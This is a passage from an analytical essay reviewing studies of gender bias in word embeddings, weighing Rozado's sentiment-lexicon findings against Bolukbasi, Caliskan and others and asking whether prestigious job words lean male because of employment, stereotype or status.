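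The Twitter model is the only one in which Rozado finds no apparent overall gender bias. It is also the weakest of the seven on his tests of embedding quality, which compare similarity scores with human judgements and check the answers to analogies. It averages 0.36 on these tests, while the others score between 0.47 and 0.58. Poor vectors would weaken any correlation, but they probably don't fully explain the result. On an axis from ugly to beautiful, the Twitter model's correlation with positive words is 0.42, about two thirds of the average for the other six. On the axis from men to women, it is about a quarter of their average. So people on Twitter may have written about women and men in more similar terms, at least in their use of positive and negative words.

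First names are the larger exception. In five of the seven embeddings the correlation is close to zero. In the GloVe model of Wikipedia and newswire, positive words lean slightly towards male names, and in the fastText model of Common Crawl they lean towards female names about as strongly as towards *woman*. This matters for the practical argument because a program that handles people's records often has only a name from which to infer someone's sex. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' search example, having pleasant words near *woman* in the embedding would not help Mary's page outrank John's.

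### Seventeen lexicons instead of one

The result might depend on the choice of lexicon, so Rozado repeated the test with sixteen others. Some are large general lists that researchers use to detect the mood of a text. Others are short lists of personality words from websites, and one is the list of 50 pleasant and unpleasant words from the Word Embedding Association Test. The table shows some of the results from the 2019 version, averaged over the seven embeddings.

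| Lexicon | Words | Men to women | Masculine to feminine | Male to female names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | 7,062 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Opinion Lexicon | 6,786 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| NRC Emotion Lexicon | 5,555 | 0.14 | 0.18 | −0.01 |
| Harvard General Inquirer | 3,623 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Character traits | 762 | 0.16 | 0.21 | −0.09 |
| Conflict and cooperation | 294 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
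| Personality adjectives | 197 | 0.16 | 0.22 | −0.15 |
| WEAT words | 50 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Weighted average of all seventeen | | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.02 |

All seventeen correlations on the axis from men to women are above zero, so the direction is consistent, but the effect is a little smaller than it is with the main lexicon. The correlation is 0.19 with the Harvard list and between 0.11 and 0.14 with the other large lists. The weighted average over all of them is 0.14, which corresponds to about 58 random pairs in 100.

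The correlations on the first-name axis have no consistent direction. They are negative for the lists of character traits and personality adjectives, which means that flattering descriptions of a person are slightly closer to male names. The lists are short and the correlations are weak, and I would not be surprised if they vanished with a different set of names, but they do not support the idea that embeddings associate female names with more favorable descriptions than male names.

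The results for the different lexicons agree closely, with an average correlation of 0.84, and Rozado takes this as a sign that they all measure much the same thing. But part of the agreement comes from overlap between the lexicons. The seventeen lists have about 30,000 entries but only 15,635 different words, and six of the sixteen extra lists come from the General Inquirer itself. The embeddings overlap too, since three of the seven come from Common Crawl. The pattern has therefore passed fewer independent tests than the number of lexicons and embeddings suggests.

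Rozado concludes from the 50 WEAT words that such a short list can mislead. They give a correlation of 0.02 on the axis from men to women, where nearly every other list gives at least 0.10. The arithmetic supports him, because with 50 words a measured correlation of 0.02 is compatible with a true one anywhere between about −0.26 and 0.30, a range that includes the results from all the other lists. The same 50 words also give 0.52 on the axis from masculinity to femininity, the highest figure of any lexicon. A researcher who had only this list could report no association or a strong one, depending on the axis.

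Rozado also compares gender with other ways of dividing people. With the Harvard lexicon, the average correlation is 0.47 on an axis from poor to rich and 0.30 on one from conservatives to liberals. It is −0.28 on one from Christians to Muslims, which means negative words lie nearer to Muslims. The figure for wealth is hard to interpret because *poor* is itself a negative word and can mean "bad". That objection does not apply to *Muslim* or *conservative*. The concern about women could therefore be overstated, both because positive words lie nearer to women on average and because larger biases against other groups had received much less attention.

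### Janitor, plumber, beggar and murderer

Rozado accepts that *programmer* and *engineer* lean male in most embeddings, and he writes that biased associations with words for women "certainly do exist", but he objects to what researchers conclude from them. *Janitor*, *plumber*, *beggar* and *murderer* also lie closer to words for men. Someone who looked only at these four words could conclude that embeddings are biased against men, by the same reasoning that leads from *programmer* and *engineer* to a bias against women. The result depends on which words are chosen, so neither list is enough to establish what he calls systemic bias. He argues that researchers need large and varied lexicons that other people have already labelled.

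The four words are an illustration, and the paper does not report how far each one leans. *Janitor* and *plumber* bear directly on whether male-leaning jobs are generally prestigious, but *beggar* and *murderer* are not jobs and bear only on whether male-leaning words are generally flattering. Four words chosen to make a point are no more representative than two, so the argument depends mainly on the lexicons.

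The criticism that the evidence is narrow applies more to the famous examples than to the whole study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, which covered 327 occupations, both prestigious and not. But a study of occupations cannot show whether words for women are closer to positive or negative words in the rest of the vocabulary.

The lexicons have the opposite weakness. A strong lean in a few dozen words barely changes an average over thousands. About 1,650 of the words in the Harvard lexicon are positive. If fifty of them were names of prestigious jobs, and all fifty moved to the extreme male end of the axis, the correlation would fall only from 0.19 to about 0.16, and the embedding would still count as favourable to women. So the aggregate sentiment result is good evidence against the claim that embeddings associate women with bad things in general, but weak evidence about job stereotypes, which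 were part of Bolukbasi and colleagues' claim. Rozado grants that even large lexicons probe only some regions of what he calls the bias space, and that their results may not apply to others.

Rozado also argues that researchers should apply their definition of bias consistently. Most engineers are men, but researchers often call the male lean of *engineer* a bias because they count any departure from equality, whatever the facts. By that definition, the male lean of *murderer* is also a bias, even though most murderers are men, and so is the male lean of negative words in general. Rozado says that embeddings are biased against men in this conditional sense, but he doubts that one word should cover so many different things. In the 2019 version, he considers the objection that men might really have worse character traits on average, and replies that this doesn't matter under the prevailing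 definition, which ignores whether an association is accurate.

Bolukbasi and colleagues could accept the consistency argument with little change to their position. By their standard, *murderer* should also be neutral, since its definition is no more gendered than that of *programmer*. The argument is a stronger objection to researchers who apply the standard only where it shows harm to women.

Rozado does not test a search engine, a hiring tool or any other program built on an embedding, so he has no evidence that men are disadvantaged in practice. He says the causes of the associations are often unclear. He also points out that sentiment lexicons label words for both victims and wrongdoers as negative, so a negative association is not always an insult.

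### Why researchers might have missed the pattern

If negative words lean male in most of the popular embeddings, it is unclear why none of the 28 papers considered bias against men, and Rozado says he cannot prove an explanation. One possibility is that the first papers happened to be about bias against women and later papers followed them, as often happens in science.

His longest explanation is political. He cites studies showing that Democrats greatly outnumber Republicans in most departments of elite American research universities. He argues that people with liberal views are especially sensitive to discrimination against women and ethnic minorities, and that researchers' existing beliefs affect which questions they choose and how they receive the results. A whole field could therefore look for bias against some groups and overlook bias against others.

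The evidence for this is indirect. Rozado reports no data on the politics of the people who wrote the 28 papers on word embeddings, and party registration among professors in general is weak evidence of their views. He also acknowledges that this account doesn't explain why researchers had paid little attention to bias against Muslims as well. Liberal academics should have been keen to find bias against religious minorities, and the embeddings associate Muslims with negative words more strongly than they do either sex.

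He therefore adds a technical reason, which is that researchers may have studied gender because embeddings capture it unusually well and so gave them clear results. An occupation's gender lean in an embedding correlates very strongly with the share of women who do the job, whereas its position on a political axis correlates only modestly with how its members donate to campaigns. This difference would explain why researchers preferred gender to politics or class, but not why they looked only for harm to women, since an embedding that captures the lean of *engineer* should capture the lean of *murderer* just as well. The habit of following the first papers better explains the focus on women, because those papers were about jobs, and anyone worried about discrimination in hiring had an obvious reason to keep looking there.

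Rozado was more cautious in the published 2020 paper than in the 2019 version. He changed his description of the concerns about gender from "probably exaggerated" to "perhaps overstated". In 2019 he also said outright that embeddings contain no systemic bias against women, and that the neglect of other biases "likely reflects" a bias among the researchers. In the published paper, he described gender bias as "multifaceted" and often opposite to what is usually reported, and gave researcher bias as one of several explanations for the neglect.

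He recommends more precise terms, open-ended searches for every kind of bias, and adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design and run a study together. He writes that he is "almost certainly infused with biases himself", and has published his code, lexicons and word lists so that others can check the results.

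## The view that women are portrayed as pleasant and men as powerful

The measurements of Bolukbasi and colleagues and of Rozado could both be right, because an embedding can place *captain* and *architect* nearer to men and still place pleasant words, on the whole, nearer to women. On a third view, both findings reflect one familiar stereotype, in which women are nice and men are in charge. The main evidence comes from Caliskan and colleagues, who consider embeddings biased and nevertheless found that pleasant words lean female. They do not cite Rozado's paper and used a different lexicon and measure of lean, so their result is a useful check on its aggregate sentiment result.

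### Pleasantness, activity and power

Caliskan and colleagues used a lexicon that rates each word on three scales: valence (how pleasant it is), arousal (how active or intense it is), and dominance (how much control or power it conveys). A tradition in psychology treats these as the basic dimensions of a word's meaning. Saif Mohammad, who created the lexicon, collected the ratings online by showing people small sets of words and asking which word in each set ranked highest and which lowest.

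About 19,700 of these words have vectors in both embeddings the researchers studied, a GloVe model trained on web text up to 2014 and a fastText model trained on web text from 2017. They calculated each word's gender lean with the single-word form of WEAT, then correlated the leans with the ratings. In the table, a positive number means that words with higher ratings tend to lean more female. The "strong leans" columns cover only words with an effect size of at least 0.8 in either direction.

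| Rating | GloVe, all words | GloVe, strong leans | fastText, all words | fastText, strong leans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Arousal | −0.12 | −0.16 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Dominance | −0.20 | −0.28 | −0.07 | −0.09 |

The directions are the same in both embeddings. Pleasant words lean female, while active and powerful words lean male. All the correlations are small, though. If ratings and leans follow bell curves, the more powerful of two random words leans further male about 57 times in 100 in GloVe and about 52 times in fastText. The more pleasant word leans further female about 52 times in 100 in GloVe and 55 times in fastText. The link between men and power is therefore the clearer half of the pattern in GloVe, and the link between women and pleasantness is the clearer half in fastText. Someone who had seen only the fastText results would have little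 reason to talk about power. (The paper's text gives 0.09 for valence and −0.19 for dominance, slightly different from the GloVe figures in its tables.)

Caliskan and colleagues point out that most of the correlations are larger among words that lean strongly toward one gender. Much of that increase is automatic, because leaving out words near the middle of a scale strengthens almost any correlation.

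The two halves of the pattern also partly hide each other. In this lexicon, pleasant words tend to be powerful words, with a correlation of 0.49. If female-leaning words were simply more pleasant, they should be slightly more powerful as well, but they are slightly less so. A partial correlation separates the two ratings by estimating how strongly lean and valence go together among words of equal dominance. With *g* for gender lean, *v* for valence and *d* for dominance, the formula is

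$$r_{gv\cdot d}=\frac{r_{gv}-r_{gd}\,r_{vd}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{gd}^2)(1-r_{vd}^2)}}$$

Caliskan and colleagues do not report partial correlations, but their figures are enough to calculate them. Among equally powerful words, the correlation between female lean and pleasantness is 0.20 in GloVe, calculated as (0.07 + 0.20 × 0.49) / 0.854, and also 0.20 in fastText. Both are stronger than the raw correlations. Among equally pleasant words, the correlation between female lean and dominance is −0.27 in GloVe and −0.16 in fastText.

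It makes sense to consider pleasantness (valence) and power (dominance) together, since looking at either one alone understates the pattern. The pattern is still weak, though, as the two together account for about 8% of the variation in how words rank by gender lean in GloVe and less than 5% in fastText.

### Which words lean each way

The correlations do not show which words produce them. To find out what gendered words are about, Caliskan and colleagues took the 1,000 most frequent words in GloVe with at least a medium female lean and the 1,000 most frequent with at least a medium male lean. They used a clustering program to divide each set into eleven groups of words with similar vectors, then named the groups.

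The male groups include engineering, big technology companies, sport, religion, and war and violence. The female groups include beauty, fashion, cooking, health and relationships, and two groups of sexual slurs and pornographic terms. These two groups also include ordinary words such as *girls*, *teen*, *webcam* and *Asian*.

These groups only partly fit the stereotype. *Beautiful*, *charming* and *lovely* are pleasant words that lean female, and *army*, *battle* and *kill* are forceful, mostly unpleasant words that lean male. But the sexual slurs, which are unpleasant, also lean female, contrary to the stereotype of women as pleasant. Caliskan and colleagues describe the results as explicit negative stereotypes of both sexes. The groups also depend on the source text, a web scrape that includes a great deal of advertising and pornography, so another kind of text might produce different groups.

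Caliskan and colleagues also expected verbs to lean male, because people stereotype men as more active. In fastText, 613 of the 10,000 most frequent male-leaning words are verbs, compared with 482 of the female-leaning ones. But GloVe shows the opposite, with 594 male-leaning verbs and 769 female-leaning ones. Adjectives are more common among female-leaning words in both embeddings, though only by 570 to 524 in fastText. The researchers suggest that writers describe women more because they treat men as the norm.

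They see further evidence of this "masculine default" in the most common words. Of the 1,000 most frequent words, 77% lean male in GloVe and 65% in fastText. These figures include leans of any size, and only 215 of the 1,000 GloVe words have at least a medium lean, 178 of them male and 37 female. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) found in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics Based on Word Embeddings* that frequent words lean male even in text whose words are in random order, so part of the imbalance comes from the way the lean is calculated.

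A general male lean makes findings about any one subject harder to interpret. Caliskan and colleagues examined 965 words related to big technology companies. In GloVe, half have at least a small male lean and 24% at least a small female lean. The researchers consider this a sign of bias in an influential industry. But among the 10,000 most frequent GloVe words on all subjects, the shares are 50% and 23%. Unless the technology words are much rarer than those 10,000, they are about as male-leaning as common words.

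### Men as the standard person

Words for people in general give more direct evidence of a masculine default. *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men* (Bailey, Williams and Cimpian, 2022) compared 30 of these words, such as *person*, *someone* and *humanity*, with 38 words for women and 36 for men. In a fastText embedding of web text from 2017, the words for people were closer to the words for men than to the words for women. The average difference in cosine similarity was only 0.017, but it was consistent enough to give an effect size of 0.47, close to the usual threshold for a medium effect.

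The researchers found a smaller difference in the same direction for 538 words for personality traits and 252 verbs that describe what people do. They repeated the work with a GloVe embedding and with an embedding of medical research and clinical notes. They got similar results after removing words like *he*, which writers sometimes use for a person of either sex. Words for men were not significantly more frequent than words for women in the web text, so a surplus of writing about men doesn't seem to explain the result.

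If words for people lean male in general, both flattering and unflattering ones will tend to do so, which could help explain why *engineer* and *murderer* both lean male. Bailey and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it would not account for job titles like *nurse* that lean strongly female.

Their results also cast doubt on the idea that embeddings portray men as powerful. The researchers picked 145 traits that all their raters considered more typical of one sex. Words for women were closer to traits considered typical of women, such as *cheerful* and *gullible*, than to traits considered typical of men, such as *outspoken* and *grumpy*. Words for men were about equally close to both kinds. A second list of traits and the list of verbs showed the same pattern, but the evidence from both trait lists is weak, with p-values just under 0.05.

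So *outspoken* may lean male because it is far from the words for women, rather than because it is especially close to the words for men. The lean is a difference between two cosines, so it cannot be used to tell which explanation is right. Bailey and colleagues' results suggest that the embedding links women to a narrow range of traits and men to almost any trait. This is also consistent with the weak dominance result in fastText, because men linked to every kind of trait will not stand out for power.

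### Praise for looks and praise for conduct

How much a pleasant portrayal helps women depends on what writers praise them for. Embeddings are poorly suited to showing this, because if *beautiful* often appears near *woman*, it may describe the woman, her dress or the street she lives on. Hoyle, Wolf-Sonkin and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling*, avoided this problem by using grammar. They took 3.5 million digitized books in which software had already marked the grammatical links between words, and collected the adjectives that directly describe male or female nouns, such as *uncle* or *queen*. This gave them about 37 million noun-adjective pairs. A statistical model then identified the positive, negative and neutral adjectives most distinctive of each sex.

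The most distinctive positive adjectives for women include *beautiful*, *lovely*, *chaste* and *fertile*, and those for men include *just*, *rational*, *brave* and *reliable*. The negative ones include *barren* and *nagging* for women, and *lawless* and *brutal* for men. When Hoyle and colleagues sorted the 200 most distinctive adjectives of each type by meaning, those for women were more often about bodies and feelings, while the positive ones for men were often about behavior. The praise in these books therefore differs in the way the third view predicts. A sentiment lexicon would count both *beautiful* and *brave* as positive, although only *brave* suggests that someone could take charge.

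The same study found no significant difference between the sexes in the share of positive or negative adjectives, so it does not support the claim that writers describe women more favorably overall. The only significant difference was that adjectives for men were more often neutral. However, a test with 200 adjectives on each side could easily miss a tendency as slight as the one in the embeddings. The researchers also combined books from all years, so the results are weak evidence about current writing.

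### Why psychologists do not treat praise as harmless

Around 1990, long before anyone looked for similar patterns in embeddings, the psychologists Alice Eagly and Antonio Mladinic found that people tend to evaluate women more positively than men. This became known as the "women are wonderful" effect, and Caliskan and colleagues mention it as a parallel to their valence result. The effect can be quite small. *Catching Up with Wonderful Women* (Krys, Capaldi and colleagues, 2018) analyzed how 4,519 students in 44 cultures rated photographs of men and women for honesty and intelligence. On a scale from 1 to 7, women scored 4.69 on average and men 4.59, an effect size of 0.16.

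*Bad but Bold* (Glick, Lameiras and colleagues, 2004) provides the closest human parallel to the embedding results. It reports a survey of 8,360 people in 16 nations, who saw men's traits as less positive than women's but more powerful. Caliskan and colleagues found the same combination in the correlations for valence and dominance, but the agreement does not show that either pattern causes the other.

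The theory of ambivalent sexism connects praise with inequality. Glick and Fiske argued in *Hostile and benevolent sexism* (1997) that sexism includes more than dislike. Hostile sexism is resentment of women, especially those who seek power. Benevolent sexism consists of attitudes that feel positive to the person who holds them, such as the belief that men should protect women or that women are purer than men. On this theory, these attitudes are sexist because they reward women for keeping to traditional roles. For example, a man may sincerely admire a colleague's kindness and therefore consider her too gentle to run the department.

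In *An ambivalent alliance*, Glick and Fiske (2001) report results from more than 15,000 people in 19 nations. Hostile and benevolent sexism both predicted inequality between women and men across countries. Women consistently rejected hostile sexism but often accepted benevolent sexism, especially in the most sexist cultures.

A later survey of 62 nations is the largest of its kind, according to Anglia Ruskin University's *Towards Gender Harmony*. In countries where people agreed more with benevolent sexism, fewer women were in paid work and women did a larger share of the housework. These comparisons cannot show that the attitudes cause the inequality, because an unequal society could also produce the attitudes. In some experiments, however, women who read benevolently sexist statements became less willing to join collective action for equality, which suggests that the attitudes do have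 an effect.

In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology about their review of 654 studies, Orly Bareket and Susan Fiske describe how this can happen at work. For example, a manager may give a woman easier or safer tasks out of kindness, which denies her the chance to show what she can do.

*Behind Closed Doors*, a 2026 paper in *Organization Science*, argues that people also think women are more likely than men to undermine others in private to get ahead. If so, "pleasant" is a better description of how people expect women to behave in public than of what they believe about women in general.

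The warning by Bolukbasi and colleagues about *attractive* and *professional* draws on this theory, which they cited in 2016. They made the argument before Rozado's findings appeared, so they did not invent it to explain those findings away. The argument holds only if the flattering link comes at the expense of the useful one.

The geometry of an embedding does not force *woman* to lose its link with *professional* as it gains one with *attractive*. For a vector of length one, the squares of its cosines with directions at right angles to each other cannot add up to more than 1. If *attractive* and *professional* were at right angles and *woman* had a cosine of 0.3 with each, the squares would add up to only 0.18, so both links could still grow. Whether one link weakens as the other strengthens therefore depends on the text and has to be measured. Bailey and colleagues come closest to measuring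 this. They found that words for women are further than words for men from most trait words, but they did not test whether links with flattering words cause this distance.

### What would count against this view

It is unclear whether any result could count against the third view. If unpleasant words lean female, its supporters can call the embedding hostile to women, and if pleasant words lean female, they can call it benevolently sexist. Supporters can also treat unflattering views of men as bias against women. Glick and colleagues argue that hostile attitudes toward men also support gender inequality, because they present men as made for dominance. If praise and insults for either sex all count as bias against women, the direction of the sentiment results cannot be evidence for or against such a bias.

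The view can be tested, because it predicts that among equally pleasant words, the more powerful ones lean male. It would be contradicted if the partial correlation between lean and dominance, controlling for pleasantness, were zero or showed powerful words leaning female. The figures from Caliskan and colleagues match the prediction, clearly in GloVe and less clearly in fastText.

The view also predicts that words like *brilliant*, *decisive* and *authoritative* lean male, while words like *kind* and *pretty* lean female. If both groups leaned equally far female, there would be no trade-off between being liked and being respected, and the female lean of positive words would be hard to describe as anything but favorable to women. Caliskan and colleagues did not divide pleasant words in this way. Hoyle and colleagues' results agree with the prediction, but they come from adjectives in books,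 not from an embedding.

These tests show only whether the stereotype exists. Someone who agrees with Rozado could accept that it does but deny that it is a bias against women in particular, since it also links men with violence. Showing that the stereotype's flattering view of women harms them requires evidence about people's lives. The theory of benevolent sexism makes a prediction about such evidence that could have failed. If praise helps keep women in traditional roles, the preference for women should be weaker where women and men are more equal.

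Krys and colleagues found that the preference for women was weaker in more gender-equal societies. Across the 44 cultures, the correlation between equality and the size of the preference was −0.50. The effect size was 0.32 in the ten least equal societies and 0.05 in the ten most equal. A stronger preference in more equal societies would have been evidence against the theory.

The gap was smaller in more equal societies because opinions of men were clearly higher there. Opinions of women were also slightly higher, though not significantly so, whereas they should have been lower if praise were a reward for staying in a traditional role. Krys and colleagues therefore suggest that in unequal societies the effect might be better described as "men-are-minimized". Their data support the link between inequality and the preference for women, but part of what needs explaining may be why people in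 unequal societies think less of men.

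## Do prestigious jobs lean male because they are prestigious?

The words "programmer" and "engineer" may lean male because most people in those jobs are men, or because the jobs are fairly prestigious. The difference matters because embeddings that link prestige itself with men could disadvantage women in any prestigious job, including jobs that mostly women do.

There are three possible explanations, and more than one may be true. The employment explanation is that a job word leans towards whichever sex mostly does the job. The stereotype explanation is that it leans towards whichever sex people imagine doing the job, which may differ from the real workforce. The status explanation is that text associates high standing with men, which pulls the names of prestigious jobs towards the male side regardless of who does them. Only the status explanation makes prestige a cause, so *janitor* and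 *plumber* are a test of that explanation.

### The share of women in each job

The employment explanation has good support. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan found in 2017 that the larger the share of women in an American occupation, the further its name leans female. Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini made the same comparison for Britain in *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018). For 62 occupations with reliable official statistics and one-word names, they measured how close each name was to male and female pronouns in a GloVe model of Wikipedia and newswire. The correlation between a job's lean and its mix of men and women was 0.57 (a later passage in the paper gives 53%). After they deleted the gender direction from every vector, the correlation fell to 0.18, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 62 jobs.

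*Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2018) compared the Google News embedding with American census data for 2015. The share of women in a job accounted for half of the variation in lean (r² = 0.499, or a correlation of about 0.71). Among jobs the researchers classed as professional, such as nurse, engineer and judge, it accounted for 60%. Jobs with about equal numbers of men and women leaned very slightly male.

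Books from 1910 to 1990 show the same link over time. On average, job words leaned male throughout, but the lean shrank between the 1950s and the 1990s as women entered more occupations. A given lean also corresponded to roughly the same share of women in an occupation in every decade. This would be unlikely if the lean were unrelated to employment, although the women's movement could have changed both the workforce and the way writers described it.

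The fit is much looser in other embeddings. In an earlier draft with the same title, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) reported an r² of 0.127 for a GloVe model of web text and 0.085 for one of Wikipedia and newswire. Sutton and colleagues used the same kind of Wikipedia and newswire model, and their correlation of 0.57 implies an r² of about 0.32. The result therefore depends heavily on which jobs and gendered words a researcher chooses. Even in the best case, employment leaves about half of the variation unexplained.

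### Leans that follow stereotypes

A job's gender stereotype predicts its lean better than the share of women working in it does. Garg and colleagues had stereotype scores for 44 of their occupations, based on ratings that crowd workers gave for Bolukbasi and colleagues. The stereotype scores alone accounted for 66% of the variation in lean, and the share of women alone accounted for 45%.

In the draft, Garg and colleagues also put the stereotype scores and the share of women into one regression, which estimates the effect of each while holding the other constant. The scores kept a strong association with lean (p < 0.00001), but the share of women no longer had a detectable one (p > 0.2). The published version omits this regression but reports that jobs that lean further female than their workforce predicts also tend to be jobs that the crowd workers rated as more female than their workforce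 predicts, with a correlation of 0.81.

This is good evidence that the leans reflect more than employment figures, but weaker evidence that employment has no effect of its own. Given how well each measure predicts the leans alone, the joint result is possible only if the stereotype scores and employment shares correlate at roughly 0.7 to 0.85. A regression on 44 jobs cannot reliably separate the effects of two predictors that correlate so strongly.

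The employment figures are probably also the noisier of the two predictors, and noise in one predictor makes the other look more important. The researchers matched census categories to single words by hand, so chemical engineers and electrical engineers both count as *engineer*. They also compared 2015 employment with an embedding of older news.

Ambiguous words add to the noise. *Secretary* heads the draft's list of jobs that lean further male than their workforce predicts, and it is also among the most male-leaning jobs in Sutton and colleagues' study, probably because in much of this text a secretary is a member of a government. *The presence of occupational structure in online texts* (Kmetty, Koltai and Rudas, 2020) sorted job words by similarity and placed *secretary* beside *commissioner*, *treasurer* and *mayor*. The secretaries counted in the census work in offices, and most of them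 are women.

The other nine jobs that lean further male than predicted are mechanic, musician, architect, janitor, carpenter, broker, geologist, accountant and economist. The ten that lean further female are nurse, housekeeper, gardener, clerk, librarian, sailor, judge, artist, dancer and painter. The researchers classify five of the ten male-leaning jobs as professional, compared with three of the ten female-leaning ones. This difference fits the status explanation, but it would often arise by chance in lists this short. *Janitor*, *mechanic* and *carpenter* are evidence against the explanation, since they are low-status jobs that lean further male than their workforces would suggest.

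### Four kinds of job

To tell whether a job's gender leaning follows employment or status, one has to look at jobs where the two predict different leanings. The table sorts eight jobs by status and by which gender mostly does them in the United States or Britain.

| | Mostly men | Mostly women |
|---|---|---|
| Higher status | physicist, mathematician: lean male | pharmacist, psychologist: lean female |
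| Lower status | carpenter, janitor: lean male | receptionist, hairdresser: lean female |

Sociologists often rank jobs with the International Socio-Economic Index (ISEI), which combines the typical education and income of the people who do them. In Kmetty and colleagues' lists, scores range from 14 for a maid to 87 for a geologist. A physicist scores 85 and a mathematician 82, compared with 39 for a receptionist, 31 for a hairdresser, 27 for a carpenter and 22 for a janitor.

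All eight words lean towards the sex that mostly does the job, whatever the job's status. However, the leans come from several studies and embeddings, and most of these jobs were included because they were at one end of a study's list. *Janitor* and *housekeeper* make a clearer comparison because both jobs involve cleaning for low pay, yet *janitor* leans male and *housekeeper* leans female.

So a word can lean male without naming a prestigious job, which rules out the claim that status alone produces the pattern. Status could still have a smaller effect. Most janitors are men, so the employment explanation predicts that *janitor* will lean male. If status also mattered, *janitor* would still lean male, but less than the word for a prestigious job with the same share of men.

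### The regression that would decide the matter

A regression on a large set of jobs could measure this smaller effect. With positive numbers for a female lean, it would be

$$\text{lean}_i=\alpha+\beta\,\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}+\gamma\,s_i+\delta\,\log f_i+\varepsilon_i$$

where, for each job *i*, *p* is the share of women, *s* a prestige score, *f* how often the word occurs and ε whatever remains unexplained. The status explanation predicts that γ is negative, so that among jobs with the same share of women, the more prestigious ones lean further male. If employment is the whole story, γ is zero.

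A simple average over prestigious jobs can't show whether prestige itself makes jobs lean male, because the average also depends on how many of those jobs are done mostly by men. Suppose that prestige has no effect, and that every job done mostly by men has a lean of −0.10 and every job done mostly by women has a lean of +0.10. If eight of ten prestigious jobs are mostly male, their average lean is −0.06. If low-prestige jobs are evenly split, their average lean is zero.

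Word frequency belongs in the regression because it could make prestigious jobs look more male even without any link between men and status. Kmetty and colleagues noticed that higher-status jobs tend to have more common names in their web text, and Valentini and colleagues found that common words lean male even when the text is in random order.

The choice of score also matters. ISEI is based on education and income, whereas scales such as Treiman's Standard International Occupational Prestige Scale use people's judgements of a job's standing. The two kinds of score can differ for jobs such as the clergy, who may have more esteem than income. A careful study would try both.

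It would also leave the crowd workers' stereotype scores out of the main regression. If people picture a man in a job because the job is prestigious, the stereotype score already includes part of the effect of prestige, and controlling for the score would remove that part from the estimate.

Such a study also needs many jobs. With the 66 occupations in Garg and colleagues' main comparison, the smallest correlation between prestige and lean that it would have an 80% chance of detecting, with the other variables held constant, is about 0.34. With 204 occupations, the number Kmetty and colleagues used in web text, the smallest is about 0.2.

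### How close existing studies come

Garg and colleagues' separate analysis of professional jobs is a rough version of this test. If professional standing made words lean male, a professional job with equal numbers of men and women should lean further male than an equally balanced job in general. On the researchers' scale, where negative numbers indicate a male lean, the confidence interval for a balanced job runs from −0.021 to −0.002 over all occupations and from −0.026 to 0 over professional ones. These intervals are nearly the same, so there is no sign that professional standing adds to the male lean. However, the comparison could easily miss a modest effect, because the first group includes all the professional jobs and "professional" is a loose label that here covers auctioneers and students.

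The book embeddings fit the status explanation better. The 2017 draft gives the ten most male-leaning and ten most female-leaning jobs for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s. Architects, lawyers, engineers, surveyors and scientists fill much of the male lists. Manual trades take only six of the ninety places, and *carpenter* and *mechanic* never appear. *Janitor*, meanwhile, is among the ten most female-leaning jobs in three of the nine decades and *sailor* in another partly overlapping three, though nearly all sailors were men. (Because job words in these books lean male on average, some words on the female lists may just lean male less than the others.)

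Status cannot explain everything in these lists either. *Dentist* is on the female side in seven of the nine decades, though most dentists were men at the time. This may be because it shares health care vocabulary with *nurse*. Garg and colleagues warn against reading much into single words, because the vectors are noisy.

Kmetty and colleagues measured the similarity of every pair among 204 job words in a fastText model of web text, then used factor analysis to find the main patterns in those similarities. When they allowed three patterns, the main one had a correlation of 0.71 with the ISEI status scale and put 75% of job pairs in the same order as ISEI. When they allowed four, the additional one was gender, with receptionist, waitress, babysitter, manicurist and hairdresser at the top. They found a similar gender pattern in text from Wikipedia and news.

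Job words therefore contain a good deal of information about status, much of it distinct from gender. But this kind of factor analysis is designed to pick out distinct patterns, so some overlap could remain. The five jobs at the top of the gender pattern also all have fairly modest status. Kmetty and colleagues did not test whether higher-status jobs lean male after controlling for the share of women.

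*The Geometry of Culture* (Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans, 2019) compared an axis from poor to rich with a gender axis in word embeddings trained on millions of twentieth-century books. The rich end pointed slightly towards the female side, which suggests that writing did not link every form of high standing with men. The ten nouns furthest towards wealth in the 1900s included *perfume*, *jewels* and *gems*, which all leaned strongly female. The researchers suggest that women in rich families displayed wealth that men controlled.

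In sociology articles, by contrast, wealth leaned male in the second half of the century, probably because sociologists were writing about inequality between women and men. We can't infer much about jobs from either result, because wealth in general differs from occupational prestige, and *perfume* affects the angle between the axes as much as *architect* does.

An axis from poor to rich also measures a job's standing badly. Kozlowski and colleagues asked 398 people to rate words, including eleven occupations, and compared the ratings with the Google News embedding. When people saw a clear difference in class between two occupations, the axis ordered them correctly only 61% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A gender axis ordered occupations correctly 94% of the time when people saw a clear difference in gender. A proper test should therefore use prestige scores from outside the embedding.

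Each of these studies has part of what the regression needs, but none includes it, so whether prestige has an effect of its own remains open. The employment and stereotype explanations can account for *programmer* and *engineer* without a prestige effect.

### What the examples can show

Bolukbasi and colleagues and Rozado both relied on examples that cannot separate prestige from employment. The 2016 lists of extreme occupations seem to follow rank, with *captain* and *architect* at the male end and *receptionist* and *housekeeper* at the female end. But they include only 24 of 327 occupations and don't show how the jobs in between line up.

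The impression also depends on the method. Garg and colleagues used the same Google News embedding with a different list of jobs and twenty gendered words on each side instead of *he* and *she*. Their list of the most male-leaning jobs begins with carpenter, mechanic, mason and blacksmith, and architect is sixth. Someone who saw only this list would be more likely to think of manual work than prestige. The most female-leaning jobs include librarian, teacher and designer as well as housekeeper and cashier.

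Rozado's low-status words are a fair reply to anyone who infers a link with prestige from *programmer* and *engineer* alone. They do not test that link, because the main text of the 2020 paper does not rank jobs by prestige or compare jobs with similar shares of women. The finding that *janitor* leans further male than the share of men in the job predicts is better evidence for Rozado's point than its male lean alone, but it concerns only one word in one embedding.

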